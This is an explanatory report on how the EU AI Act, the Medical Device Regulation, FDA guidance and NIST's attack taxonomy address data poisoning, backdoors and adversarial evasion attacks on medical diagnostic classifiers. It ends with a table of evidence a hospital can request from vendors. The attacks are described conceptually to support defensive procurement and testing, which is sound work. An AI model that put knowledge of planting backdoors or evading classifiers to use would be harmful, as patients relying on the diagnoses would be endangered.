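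Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit than any binding American rule. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It also requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoning of pretrained components, and adversarial examples.

Most diagnostic classifiers count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from a notified body (an independent organisation that checks devices before sale), or a safety component of such a device. The Medical Device Regulation usually requires this approval for software that informs a diagnosis. The manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its ordinary assessment.

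The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, manage information security risks and protect against unauthorised access. It does not mention poisoning or adversarial examples.

Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original text set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until 2 August 2028. In December 2025, it also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. A manufacturer planning a launch in 2027 or 2028 needs to check the current consolidated text, because these proposals could change when and how Article 15 applies to its product.

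The Act's high-risk rules generally apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital buying a classifier now therefore cannot assume that the vendor will ever have to make that version comply with Article 15, and may want to require compliance in the contract.

### Does the Act require adversarial testing?

Abtahi and colleagues write that the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation "lack specific requirements for adversarial testing of AI-enabled medical devices". This is literally correct. Article 15 of the AI Act does not specify which attacks to run, what perturbation budget to use or how accurate the classifier must remain. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose AI models that pose a systemic risk, and a chest X-ray classifier is very unlikely to be one.

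The claim understates what Article 15 requires. A manufacturer must have measures against poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Other articles require it to test the system, keep signed test reports and tell users the level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested for. A manufacturer would find it hard to show that a measure against adversarial examples works unless it attacked the model, and a notified body could reasonably ask for the results of those attacks.

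The words "where appropriate" are the weak point. A vendor could argue that evasion is not a realistic threat to its product because a radiologist reads every X-ray, and for some hospitals that would be fair. Another could run an old one-step attack, report high robust accuracy and say that it had tested. Until a standard is agreed, much will depend on how well the notified body understands attacks like those of Levy and colleagues, which broke defences that had looked sound.

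Abtahi and colleagues also say that the FDA's existing frameworks focus more on declining performance than on attacks. That is fair for the final documents, but the 2025 draft mentions both poisoning and evasion. They recommend that regulators require attack tests before sale and monitor for signs of poisoning afterwards, which would still go well beyond the draft.

They see another opportunity in the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data among the 27 EU member states. They want adversarial testing and security certification for vendors to be included in the measures that the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt to implement the system. Such rules could protect the data before any one manufacturer uses it.

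### Voluntary guidance and a common vocabulary

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry coalition, released previews of its AI security guidance in November 2025. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* says that the council's cybersecurity group, which has more than 400 member organisations, identified model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats. The group also called for plans to respond to such incidents and for AI devices designed with security in mind. A preview outlines what later guidance will cover, so it gives a manufacturer little to test against. A vendor that claims to follow the council's guidance should name the document and its date.

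NIST's classification of attacks, published in 2025, is more useful for writing a contract. It sorts attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. It separates evasion from poisoning and divides poisoning into attacks that damage overall performance, attacks on chosen inputs, backdoors, and direct tampering with the model. A buyer can ask the vendor to mark each category as tested, covered by another control, or left out. A vendor's claim that "we protect against poisoning" is too vague to check, because a defence that finds mislabelled images may do nothing against a clean-label backdoor.

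The classification is voluntary and contains no pass mark. It is easy to confuse with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which organises an institution's work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A vendor can follow that framework, or ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, without running a single attack. Tamang points out in the backdoor detection paper that such standards provide policies but not technical evidence. He instead labels his test results with codes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so that a hospital's security staff can see which attack each result concerns.

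### What manufacturers disclose

There is little public evidence about what makers of authorised products disclose on poisoning or evasion tests. FDA practice may be one reason. The FDA recommends that makers include security test reports in their applications, but it does not suggest giving test results to users. The information it suggests for users is mostly practical, such as network ports, software components, log files, backups and the date when support ends. If a product page doesn't mention attacks, buyers can't tell from it whether the vendor tested thoroughly or not at all.

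The FDA's advice on penetration tests is a good model for what a hospital should ask to see. The test report should give the testers' expertise, their independence from the developers, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA wants its original report. The buyer should ask for it too, since a vendor's summary may leave out the attacks that succeeded.

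Some vendors will reasonably refuse to share details that could help an attacker. The hospital can offer to read the report under a confidentiality agreement or have an independent specialist inspect it. If the vendor still cannot produce a report, the hospital should treat the claim as unsupported.

Every document should identify the model version by its hash. Otherwise, a report on last year's classifier could accompany a model that the vendor has since retrained. The hospital can calculate the hash of the installed file, or watch the vendor do so, and compare it with the hash in the documents.

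These are the documents to request before buying:

| Document | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Regulator's authorisation and the model's version history | The version on sale is the one that the regulator authorised, or differs only in ways that an approved plan allows |
| Threat model using NIST's categories | The vendor considered poisoning and evasion, and can say which attacks it left out |
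| Records of the training images and any pretrained model, with hashes and signatures | The vendor knows where both came from and can detect later changes |
| Results of poisoning and backdoor scans, including tests on backdoors planted for the purpose | The vendor searched for backdoors with methods that can find certain types |
| Report on evasion tests, with the perturbation budget, an adaptive attack and results for each diagnosis | The classifier kept the stated accuracy under the attacks tried |
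| Change control plan and the test record for the latest update | The vendor checks new data for poisoning before it releases a retrained model |
| Software bill of materials, penetration test report and the standard manufacturer's security disclosure form (MDS2) | The vendor tracks and tests the software around the model |
| Model card with results by hospital, scanner and patient group | The classifier works on untampered images from patients like the buyer's |
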